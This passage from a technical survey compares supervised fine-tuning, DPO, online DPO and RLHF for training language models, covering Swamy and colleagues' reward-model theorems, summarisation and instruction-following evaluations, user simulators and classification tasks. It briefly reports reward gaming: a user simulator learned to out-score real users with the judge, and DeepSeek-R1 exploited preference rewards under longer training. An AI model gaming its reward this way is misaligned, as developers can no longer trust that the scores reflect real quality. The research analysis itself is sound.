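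The DPO loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, because it measures only how the two responses' probabilities have moved relative to each other. If the probability of C, the preferred answer, fell from 0.1 to 0.05 and A's fell from 0.6 to 0.006, the loss with $\beta = 0.2$ would drop from 0.69 to 0.38, even though B would now have 94% of the probability. This does not happen in the example, where each response has its own logit, but it can in a real model, where responses share parameters. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes such a failure in models that had to produce output in a fixed format. Offline DPO with a small $\beta$ broke the format, while GRPO kept it 100% of the time, even without a KL penalty. GRPO explicitly penalized format errors in every sample the model wrote.

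DPO also uses only which response won, not by how much. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) subtract an offset $\Delta$ inside $\sigma$. The offset grows with the difference in quality, so a toxic response has to score further below the preferred response than a slightly dull one does. At the start of training, $\Delta = 2$ raises the weight on a pair from 0.50 to 0.88. When the offsets came from human quality ratings, the method's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human references more often than plain DPO's did, on average across sampling temperatures.

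Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on the same summarisation task, starting from the same 6-billion-parameter SFT model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human references about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. More SFT on the preferred summaries did not significantly improve the results, consistent with the small gain in *SLiC-HF*.

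In a simpler task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PPO could train on the true reward, which came from a sentiment classifier. DPO still achieved more reward at every distance from the starting policy. Since PPO had the true reward, its deficit came from the optimiser. Comparing DPO with PPO therefore cannot show whether learning a separate reward model is worthwhile.

The methods differ in three features that SFT on a fixed reference lacks. In the table, "online DPO" means that the model writes new responses during training, a judge ranks them, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs.

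| Method | Negative examples | Use of whole-response judgment | Model's own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred responses | No | Selects the text | Not necessarily |
| Filtered fine-tuning | No | Selects the text | Yes |
| Reward-weighted SFT | No | Weights the text | Usually |
| Calibration (SLiC) | Yes | Orders a pair | Optional |
| Offline DPO | Yes | Orders a pair | Only from before training |
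| Online DPO | Yes | Orders a pair | Yes, renewed |
| RLHF | Yes | Sets size and sign of update | Yes, renewed |

### Why would a reward model help?

Swamy and colleagues try to explain why two-stage methods, which fit a reward model first, usually beat offline methods such as DPO. This is surprising because the reward model learns about people's preferences only from the comparisons, and processing data can at best preserve the information it holds about its source. The policy's new samples add no human judgments either, because the reward model labels them.

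They prove that under ideal conditions the detour makes no difference at all. Any policy defines a reward for a complete response, namely its log-probability $\log \pi(y \mid x)$. The theorem assumes that the reward model can represent exactly the functions that policies define in this way, so that the two are equally expressive. It also assumes that each stage of training finds its exact optimum, which the proof takes to be unique. In the simplest version, an entropy bonus, which rewards variety, replaces the KL penalty. The argument then takes three steps:

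1. Fit a policy directly to the comparisons, using $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula. Call the result $\hat\pi$.
2. Fit a reward model to the same comparisons. It maximises the same likelihood over the same set of functions, so the result is $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$.
3. Run RL on $\hat r$ with the entropy bonus:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\hat r(y) - \log \pi(y)\right] = \max_\pi\; -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)$$

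The maximum is at $\pi = \hat\pi$, so RL returns the policy from step 1. With the KL penalty restored, a second theorem shows that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum if the model can represent the best of all possible policies. Neither result requires a large dataset or one that covers every kind of response.

SPIN is a method that treats demonstrations as preferred and the model's own samples as rejected. A further theorem shows that its expected update equals that of SFT when the loss is linear. Lowering the probability of all the model's samples equally has no average effect, because $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero over those samples. Sampling from the model therefore helps only if something distinguishes the good samples from the bad ones.

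### The experiments on Reddit summaries

Swamy and colleagues then tried to reproduce the theorem's conditions with Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each on human-written Reddit summaries and then on about 93,000 human comparisons. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy and learned from the same comparisons, with one extra layer to turn its output into a number.

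The offline version ran DPO on the human comparisons. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst as a new pair. Both versions used the same optimiser and settings. The team drew all the samples in one batch before training, so there was only one online round. Neither version used a policy gradient.

The online version's win rate was still about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge. An online round also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without additional human data. The reward model had evidently learned something from the comparisons that the policy had not.

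More training does not explain the difference. The offline and online runs from the SFT model took the same number of steps, and after a first pass of offline DPO, a second offline pass did not do as well as an online round. The online policy also did not merely learn to produce responses that GPT-4o judges favorably, since an online round also improved the policy's score on the underlying objective, which combines the likelihood of the human comparisons with closeness to the starting policy.

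### Rival explanations

One proposed explanation for the gap is that offline DPO controls drift badly. Its loss covers only responses in the dataset, so the policy can move far from the starting policy on other responses. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. But in earlier work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not close it completely, and both versions in their own experiment used the same form of regularisation.

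Another possible explanation is that extra samples make the search easier even when they add no information, just as filling in more squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve even though the original squares already determined the solution. To test this, the team added the prompts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the number of pairs for the online round but barely changed the win rate.

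Reward models might also benefit more than policies from varied data, and the human comparisons covered summaries from many different models. To test this, the team built a narrower dataset in which every summary came from the SFT model and GPT-4o chose the winners. Adding an online round after offline DPO still helped.

In the same test, however, an online round starting from the SFT model did only about as well as offline DPO. The offline pairs now also came from the policy, and training a reward model first gave no advantage in the first round. Swamy and colleagues call this unsurprising, because the reward model was just relabelling samples from the same policy. But it suggests that part of the gap in the main experiment arose because the online pairs came from the policy itself, while the human comparisons covered other models' summaries.

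They reject the idea that fresh samples are valuable in themselves, because a reward model determines the optimal policy, which one could in principle compute without sampling. It is true that samples add no new information, but the argument explains practice less well. Nobody can do that computation for a language model, so training uses samples to find which responses the reward model scores highly.

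The last rival explanation is that reward models generalise better to new responses. The team compared ordinary reward models with policies used as reward models, with and without DPO's reference term. The ordinary reward models predicted held-out human choices best, and the DPO models did worst. The ranking was the same when the models were used to pick the best of many new samples. Reward models therefore do generalise better, but this advantage appears even on familiar data and itself needs explaining.

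### Easier to judge than to write

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is that recognising a good summary takes a simpler rule than writing one. They compare it to a maze, where checking that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than finding the right direction at every junction.

The difference has a mathematical form. The policy that is optimal for a reward $r$, with the entropy bonus, chooses each next token using the score

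$$Q(s, a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ continuing } (s, a)} e^{r(y)}$$

where $s$ is the text so far and $a$ a possible next token. The judge scores one finished text. The policy's score for a single token already summarises every way the text could continue. Fitting a policy directly to comparisons means learning $Q$, which can be complicated even when $r$ is simple.

The theorem did not account for any of this because it treated all functions in the set alike. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data. If the true reward is simple, fitting a reward model finds a simple function, and RL then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple reward models, whereas offline training searches among all policies. A final theorem states that RL on the best simple reward model gives the same policy as a direct fit restricted to this smaller group, provided the policy can represent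 that reward model's optimum exactly. In their later NeurIPS abstract, Swamy and colleagues describe the benefit of the two-stage method as needing less data.

They report that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many samples nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and that a much larger one did no better. They take this as evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. The results in *SLiC-HF* only partly support this explanation. Its larger writing model was much better than the small one, as the explanation requires, but its smaller judging models did not train reliably.

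### Two tests that remove the gap

If the explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues constructed two such tasks.

In one experiment, the model summarised each post in two words. GPT-4o wrote the training summaries and compared them. A two-word summary requires almost no planning, so a model that judges summaries and a policy that writes them have to learn much the same thing. Adding an online round after offline DPO raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point, measured on 6,000 posts.

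The other experiment kept full-length summaries but replaced the human preferences with ROUGE-L, which counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a human reference. A perfect judge would need to know the reference for every post, and could therefore write it out as the summary. The online round gave no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy could still improve.

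Both results match the prediction, but each change affects more than the relative difficulty of judging. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve. In the ROUGE test, the reward model has no access to the reference for a new post, so its scores may be too inaccurate to help.

The team also varied the number of comparisons. The advantage should vanish with unlimited data, because the comparisons would then determine the policy. On Reddit summaries, the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 points for every fraction of the dataset they used. They infer that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the policy. The constant gap is consistent with their explanation but does not test it, since other explanations would also allow one.

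### Objections and later tests

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, ask what happens when the models cannot represent the true reward or the best policy. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the answer depends on which model falls short:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO is at least as good |
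| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

If both fall short but are equally expressive, RLHF and DPO again perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform them. The Pythia experiment was similar, but Swamy and colleagues' online DPO used only the reward model's predictions to compare its new samples, while the theorem's version uses true human preferences.

Shi and colleagues prove that when data is limited and the reward is simple, the two-stage method can have the kind of advantage Swamy and colleagues proposed. Suppose the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features of a response. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least on the order of $d/n$, while a reward model designed to use few features can reduce this to about $k \log d / n$. If 10 of 10,000 features are relevant, DPO needs about a hundred times as many comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring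 constants. However, nobody has shown that human preferences about summaries depend on so few features.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) most directly dispute the claim that a policy used as a judge does worse because it also has to learn to write. A policy can rank two responses correctly without learning to write the better one, because it compares how much each response's probability has changed from its starting value. A good response can win the comparison by rising from one in a trillion to one in a billion, even though the model will still almost never write it.

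One demonstration used Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model used as an implicit judge identified the correct route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. When the same model generated routes, none were correct.

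Razin and colleagues instead blame the implicit reward models' reliance on particular words. In one experiment, they trained implicit and ordinary reward models to prefer hand-written replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. Both learned this perfectly, but when the team paraphrased the replies, the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2% while the ordinary models' stayed perfect. The three-answer example shows part of the likely reason: a DPO update on A and C taught the model nothing about B. An ordinary reward model scores a reply using the network's internal representation of the text, which tends to be similar for sentences that mean the same thing.

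On real chat data, ordinary reward models also did better on new, paraphrased, and translated responses. They had no consistent advantage when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code.

This undermines one step in Swamy and colleagues' argument, that a policy predicts human choices poorly because it must learn the harder skill. It leaves open whether the two-stage method finds better policies, because Razin and colleagues measured how well models judge, not how well trained policies write. The route experiment illustrates the trouble with direct training, since fitting the comparisons almost perfectly still produced a model that was useless for generating responses. But sensitivity to wording would also explain the ROUGE result, because recognising paraphrases gives a judge no advantage when the reward counts matching words.

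It is also unclear what "easier to judge" means for a summary. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates computational gaps, as with the routes, from factual ones, as when a person recognises a name they could not recall. To check a fact, a language model may only need to choose between "true" and "false", but to state it, the model must produce a series of tokens, any of which can be wrong. Summaries and advice probably involve both kinds of gap, which the Pythia experiments do not separate.

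Later comparisons put more weight on which responses the model trains on. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary user requests. These runs all used the same outside reward model to score responses, but differed in how often they updated the model writing the responses to the latest version. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4, and accuracy on the MATH-500 problems. The MATH-500 results come from separate runs that used a program to check answers.

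| Training | AlpacaEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO, new writer every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| DPO, new writer every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 58.1% |

Renewing the samples during training added nearly 30 points on open-ended requests, and renewing them every tenth step worked almost as well as renewing them every step. GRPO, the only policy-gradient method in the table, did no better than online DPO. Swamy and colleagues tried to hold information fixed, but this comparison does not, because each new sample brought a new score from a reward model trained on other data. It does show that most of the benefit of "online RL" here came from renewing the samples.

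The reverse experiment supports the same conclusion. *Humanline* (2025) reports that in earlier work, PPO on a fixed dataset performed about as well as offline DPO. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) attributes the benefit of new samples to coverage, meaning how well the compared responses include those that a better policy would write. As the policy improves, its samples cover those responses better, which makes the next round of comparisons more informative. In the paper's experiments, DPO on the policy's own samples improved steadily over several rounds and beat the off-policy version. The paper also describes a way to choose responses before training that guarantees convergence in two rounds, so good coverage does not always require continual sampling.

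Like RL, online preference methods can only learn from what the model writes, and the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) concludes that they mostly reshape existing behaviour. They also depend on the judge. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) found that a small language model could supply useful preference labels for offline training. But when the same kind of labeller scored new samples during online DPO, results were substantially worse than with a dedicated reward model of about the same size. The paper suggests updating the judge as the policy changes, which would mean collecting new judgments during training.

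## Measured results on open-ended tasks

Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the pretrained model behind it, 85% of the time. This measures the combined effect of SFT and RL. InstructGPT also won 73.4% of comparisons with a copy of GPT-3 that had gone through SFT on labellers' demonstrations, which measures what RL and its preference data added. Published results on open-ended tasks use both kinds of baseline, so a win rate means little unless the reader knows which was used.

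### Summaries of Reddit posts

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to compare each model's summaries with those that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The labellers preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback, and 43% of the time for a supervised model ten times larger. The supervised model was fine-tuned on the Reddit users' summaries but not on the roughly 65,000 labeller comparisons used in training the smaller model, so the two models differed in training data as well as objective.

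The feedback models also wrote longer summaries. To correct for this, the team fitted a logistic regression to the human choices:

$$\log \frac{P(i \succ j)}{1 - P(i \succ j)} = a_i - a_j + b \log \frac{\ell_i}{\ell_j}$$

Here $a_i$ is the quality of policy $i$, $\ell_i$ is the length of its summary, and $b$ measures how much labellers favour length. Setting the last term to zero gives the preference expected at equal length. If $b$ were 1 and one model's summaries were 25% longer, a raw win rate of 70% would fall to 65%. The actual correction was about that large, lowering the feedback models' win rates by around five points and leaving the 6.7-billion-parameter model at about 65%. The same drop would put the small model at about 56%, still well above 43%.

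Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. They gave the larger feedback model a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit users. The feedback models led on all four scales, most clearly on coverage. That is a little surprising, because the paper's first criticism of SFT concerned invented facts, which are errors of accuracy.

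The models then received news articles without any further training. The table shows their average ratings alongside those of some rival models that had been trained on news.

| Source of the summary | Average characters | Overall quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 |
| Feedback on Reddit, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
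| T5, SFT on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Feedback training on Reddit carried over to news much better than SFT on Reddit did. SFT on news scored slightly higher than both, so supervised training on suitable data made up for the missing feedback. But the ratings rise steadily with length, and copying an article's first three sentences beat every model. Based on the team's estimates of how much each model's rating rose per extra 100 characters, the 48-character difference between the two Reddit models accounts for between a fifth and a half of their gap in quality.

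Another problem, raised by nostalgebraist, is that the people who judged the final summaries seemed to be the same ones who had supplied the training preferences. Labellers rate a model trained on Reddit summaries about as highly as the Reddit summaries themselves, and they give higher ratings to a model trained on their own preferences. Failure would have been alarming, so the success shows less than it seems to. The team had also trained its labellers to agree with the researchers, which makes the labels more consistent but means that training and testing used the same standard, which the supervised model had no chance to learn.

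### General instructions

InstructGPT's evaluation partly answers this objection. Ouyang and colleagues also collected rankings from labellers who had not been screened and had produced none of the training data. These labellers ranked the models in much the same order as the training labellers did. The paper's stated conclusion is that both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The model had therefore not merely learned the quirks of a few individuals. But both groups came from the same suppliers, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of reader.

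The SFT rival had less human data behind it than the RL model, which benefited from the labellers' rankings as well as their demonstrations.

The InstructGPT paper also reports results for GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and on T0, two collections of standard language-processing datasets rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79%. Against the ordinary SFT baseline, the FLAN model won only 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 model 26.8%. Replacing a million standard examples with a far smaller set of demonstrations written for real requests therefore made about as much difference as adding RL.

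One reason is that the standard datasets are weighted towards tasks a program can mark. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The team also thought the inputs in the standard datasets had too little variety.

### How far can good demonstrations go?

The best-known case for SFT alone is *LIMA* (2023), by Zhou, Liu and colleagues. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with the ordinary supervised loss and no preference data. People judged its answers at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65% of cases, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%. *LIMA* proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to answer in.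 With smaller models, training on sixteen times as many examples did not improve the answers, but filtering the examples for quality did.

LIMA and the models it was compared with started from different pretrained models, so the comparison cannot show what RL would have added to LIMA. "At least as good" includes ties, so people strictly preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases.

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta (2023) agreed that the quality of demonstrations matters, but chose to spend their money on comparisons instead of more demonstrations. They stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, when the SFT model's answers were often as good as those the annotators wrote by hand. The annotators switched to comparing responses and produced more than a million comparisons.

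Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) found in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* that a few thousand good demonstrations can have a large effect even among millions of others. They wanted a model to answer ethical and religious questions in keeping with Islamic scholarly traditions, for example by separating points of consensus from points on which scholars legitimately differ. Seven experts spent about a year looking for prompts that existing models handled badly, and wrote or approved better responses. The team added these 2,782 examples to a general training set of about 2.9 million, where they made up less than 0.1% of the total. It also built 5,386 preference pairs from the experts' judgments.

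The researchers trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. Three senior experts then compared the versions' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which version had written each answer.

| Comparison | First model better | Second model better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data vs. added demonstrations | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| General data vs. demonstrations and preferences | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
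| Demonstrations vs. demonstrations and preferences | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The demonstrations made a clear difference, but the preference pairs made a small one that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.166$). The comparison model was very well matched because it had trained on the same demonstrations.

The result is weaker evidence against preference training than it looks. All three versions went through a general DPO stage, including the one the paper calls "SFT-Only". The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding some extra preference data, and it involved no RL. Experts had written the preferred response in 91% of the pairs, so SFT had already mostly taught the model those answers.

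The judgments were also noisy. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was only 0.036 for the last comparison. That much noise could hide a moderate benefit.

Answer length and the choice of judges weaken the evidence for the demonstrations. The versions trained on them wrote about 340 words per answer, compared with 152 for the general model, and longer answers tended to win. Some of the extra length was intended, since the experts wanted context and reasoning. The judges had also led the teams that wrote the data. nostalgebraist's objection applies here too, but in this case SFT benefits.

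### Imitating a person without copying one reply

SFT seems like the natural way to train a model to imitate someone, but the dataset contains only one of the many things a person could say at any point in a conversation. This applies, for example, to user simulators, which developers use to test chatbots by generating what a particular person might say next.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with SFT on real users' replies. They then ran RL with a reward based on the Turing test. A larger language model saw the user's history, the real reply and the simulator's reply, and gave a score $s$ from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the simulator's is). The reward was

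$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

The cap at 5 was added because, in early trials, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. A second term penalised replies much longer or shorter than the user's.

The researchers trained two other versions from the same SFT model, using the same RL algorithm and user histories. One was rewarded for similarity in content to the real reply. The other reasoned before answering and was rewarded for reasoning that made the real reply more probable, which is close to using the SFT objective as an RL reward. This second version did worse than the other two according to an AI judge, so the researchers left it out of the human test. Switching to an RL algorithm evidently does little good if the reward still favors one particular text.

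In the human test, 360 people recruited online tried to pick the real user's reply from a pair. The table shows how often they picked the simulator's reply instead, with margins of error of five or six points.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 49% | 41% |
| RL, similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| RL, Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

On Reddit, both kinds of RL improved on SFT, with no detectable difference between the two rewards. On chat, RL with the Turing reward beat both SFT and RL with the other reward. RL started from the SFT model and trained on further data, so its gain over SFT may come partly from the extra examples. This does not affect the comparison between the two rewards.

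The chat result is also an odd measure of success. A perfect imitation would score 50%, since people could only guess, and the SFT model had already reached that level. At 57%, people mistook the simulator for the human more often than they recognised the human, which the cap was meant to prevent.

However, people may be poor at this task. An AI judge not used in training still found differences. On 100 users from a different dialogue dataset, it gave average scores of 3.27 to SFT, 3.65 to the similarity reward and 3.86 to the Turing reward, where 4 means it could not tell the difference. The Turing version also matched the content of the real replies as closely as the version trained to match them, at 0.319 against 0.313 on a scale from 0 to 1. SFT scored only 0.179, even though it was trained on one reference reply per prompt.

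### Staying in role for a whole conversation

*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated customers to test customer-service agents. Playing a customer is harder than writing one plausible reply, because the simulator may have to return one item, exchange another, and reveal its budget only when asked. The *ARGUS* simulator keeps an explicit list of unfinished tasks and updates it before each reply.

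A strong teacher model generated the SFT data, and the team kept only the steps that passed every check by an AI evaluator. RL then used the same evaluator as its reward. A different language model judged the finished conversations on consistency with the facts, obedience to the customer's instructions, completion of the goals, and format. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four pass rates, so the lowest rate affects it most.

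For the 8-billion-parameter model, RL raised the overall score on retail conversations from 83.3% to 85.8%. On airline conversations, which were not used in either training stage, the score rose from 75.9% to 80.7%. A 4-billion-parameter model improved more, by 6.6 points on retail and 7.6 points on airline.

SFT might have matched RL in those comparisons if it had used more data, so the researchers varied the number of SFT examples from 1,000 to 30,000. Scores improved up to 20,000 examples and then fell slightly, but never reached the RL model's. The next table compares the RL model with the best SFT result on each quality, regardless of how much data was used.

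| Quality | Best SFT result | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the facts | 90.2% | 95.6% |
| Obedience to instructions | 78.3% | 82.8% |
| Completion of the goals | 80.1% | 74.9% |

Both methods produced nearly perfect formatting. The SFT simulators were better at completing the goals because they were less likely to end the conversation early. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this difference arose because they rewarded each step separately. Ending the conversation early prevents later mistakes that would lower a simulator's scores. The SFT version is the better choice when conveying the customer's whole request matters most, regardless of overall score.

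The result fits the argument for whole-response reward rather well. The RL reward scored parts of the conversation, and RL fell short on a quality that only shows across the whole conversation. The team proposes adding a score for the complete dialogue.

Among these studies, the test with more SFT data comes closest to ruling out a shortage of demonstrations, but it is not conclusive because SFT drew on 296 task scenarios while the RL stage drew on 914. More examples from a narrow set of scenarios may stop helping sooner than examples from new ones would.

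### Stories and health advice

People might expect whole-response reward to help most in fiction, but one of the clearest human evaluations there did not compare RL with SFT. Motwani and colleagues used RL to improve the short stories of Qwen3-4B, which had already been instruction-tuned. The reward came from a frozen copy of the same model, which compared stories on a growing list of criteria. Training used no human preferences or stronger model.

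Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories from the trained model and the starting model, in random order. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of comparisons. The team found no sign that they favoured longer stories. Coherence improved least, with a win rate of 61.5%, compared with 66.5% for creativity.

These judges played no part in the training signal, so the objection to the early OpenAI results does not apply here. But people compared the RL model only with the starting model, so the 70.5% does not show that RL beats further SFT. The natural control would be filtered fine-tuning, with the same frozen judge selecting the stories.

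The experiments show that the form of the reward matters. On a fiction benchmark with an AI judge, RL that scored each story separately against a fixed rubric won 57.5% of comparisons with the starting model, and the full method won 73.9%. The choice of judge also matters. On another writing benchmark, the full method's win rate was 69.3% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 59.2% with Claude 4.5 Opus. When Claude scored the stories one at a time, the trained model scored slightly lower than the starting model, 40.0 against 40.8 out of 100.

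On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria, the method improved the score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric. Marking each answer separately worked almost as well as comparing answers (13.4%), provided the criteria were still introduced gradually. The team thinks this is because a judge can check whether an answer lists a drug's side effects more reliably than it can mark a story's plot.

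### How laboratories combine the stages

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team alternated between SFT and RL in four stages to train its largest models: SFT on worked reasoning, RL on problems with checkable answers, more SFT to combine reasoning with ordinary chat, and finally RL on more than 20 kinds of general task, including open-ended requests.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the main SFT stage used about 800,000 examples, a quarter of which covered writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks outside formal reasoning. The final RL stage ran for 1,700 steps, but it used rewards based on human preferences, for chat and writing, only in the last 400 because the developers found that training longer on those rewards led the model to exploit them. This finding is consistent with over-optimisation experiments.

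Smaller projects rely even more on SFT. The general recipe that Sencar and colleagues built on used about 15 demonstrations for every preference pair, and DPO instead of RL. Counting examples understates the role of preference training, though, because one RL prompt can produce many scored responses. These recipes also show only what developers chose, not how well a model would have written if they had spent the same effort on SFT.

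### Controls for length, data and judge

The studies differ in which alternative explanations they exclude.

| Study | Supervised rival | Length | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | SFT on Reddit users' summaries | Corrected | Labellers who supplied the preferences |
| Ouyang and colleagues | SFT on labellers' demonstrations | Raw win rate | Those labellers and a separate group |
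| Sencar and colleagues | SFT on the same demonstrations | Nearly equal | Experts who led the data collection |
| Wang and colleagues | The SFT model that RL started from | Penalised in training | Outsiders |
| Zheng and colleagues | SFT with up to 30,000 examples | Pass-or-fail checks | A separate language model |
| Motwani and colleagues | None in the human test | No bias found | Outsiders |

Length explains only part of reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT. On Reddit summaries, about two-thirds of the larger model's lead remained after correcting for length. Wang and colleagues' simulators improved even though training discouraged text much longer or shorter than the users' own.

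RL also outperforms SFT when the judges are people who had no part in the training, though by a smaller and less consistent margin. With the Turing reward, they found the RL simulators more convincing than the SFT ones by eight points on chat and nine on Reddit, far less than InstructGPT's margin over its SFT baseline.

Researchers have controlled for data least. None of these studies gave SFT demonstrations that cost as much to collect as the preferences did. The nearest substitute is to run SFT on the preference data, which in the *SLiC-HF* experiments achieved less than a third of the gain from training on ranked pairs. For short summaries, then, learning from comparisons keeps its advantage when each control is applied separately, and methods without a policy gradient also have this advantage. For fiction and advice, there is good evidence that RL improves a finished chat model, but none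 yet that it does so better than an equal investment in SFT.

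## Tasks with fixed answers

People often advise that SFT is enough when the answer is fixed. *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (2025) calls SFT the de facto standard for tasks with a clear-cut answer, such as classification. The advice works well for short outputs but is less reliable when the model has to reason its way to the answer, because the reasoning text can vary even when the answer is fixed.

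### One short output

Suppose a model sorts customer messages into categories, each label is a single token, and the right label has probability $p$. SFT minimises $-\log p$. RL with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for any other maximises the expected reward, which is $p$. Both objectives are optimal at $p = 1$. SFT still lowers the probability of every label except the reference, but here all of those labels are wrong, so no good answer becomes less likely.

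SFT raises the correct label's logit faster than RL does. If the model gives that label probability $p$, SFT pushes the logit up by $1 - p$, and RL pushes it up by $p(1 - p)$ on average.

| Probability of the right label | SFT push | Average RL push | Chance that 8 samples include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 99.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | almost 100% |

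When the right answer has probability $p = 0.001$, the average RL gradient is a thousand times smaller than the SFT gradient. The $1/\pi$ weight in the rewritten SFT gradient accounts for this difference. In a two-label task where training follows the average gradient exactly, RL would take about 128 times as many steps as SFT to raise the right label's probability from 0.1% to 50%, but only about 5% more steps than SFT to raise it from 50% to 99%. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges the update when successes are rare but doesn't help when the group has no successes.

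When an extracted field is several tokens long, RL's average gradient still equals the SFT gradient multiplied by the probability of the whole correct string. If an invoice number takes six tokens and the model assigns each correct token a probability of one half, RL's average gradient is 1/64 of the SFT gradient.

RL also needs the same labels as SFT here, because a program can only reward the right label if someone has supplied it.

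The two optima differ if the labels are inconsistent. When 70% of annotators label a tweet "joy" and 30% label it "love", SFT settles at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while RL without a penalty moves all the probability to "joy". Both methods make "joy" the most probable label, but the developer can see from the SFT model's probabilities how much the annotators disagreed.

*GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with GRPO on four classification datasets, using three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, with the paper's own hybrid method in the last column.

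| Dataset | Labels | Before training | SFT | GRPO | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-5) | 5 | 11.8% | 60.7% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
| Voice-assistant requests (Amazon) | 18 | 54.8% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 92.5% |
| Tweets (Emotion) | 6 | 58.8% | 91.4% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| News articles (BBC) | 5 | 81.5% | 97.7% | 95.4% | 98.5% |

SFT was more accurate than GRPO in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 1.1 to 18.6 points. On a second measure, weighted F1, GRPO scored higher in one of the 12.

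In the hybrid, the model guesses a label, reasons about it and then answers. Cross-entropy trains the guess, and RL trains the rest. The hybrid beat SFT in every combination, but by at most 1.3 points, and in one case by a single article out of 1,000. When Zeng and colleagues trained the guess with RL as well, accuracy on the film reviews dropped from 61.6% to 57.4%, below plain GRPO. The supervised part was therefore essential, and the reasoning improved little on SFT, which answers directly.

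### What the developers' guides recommend

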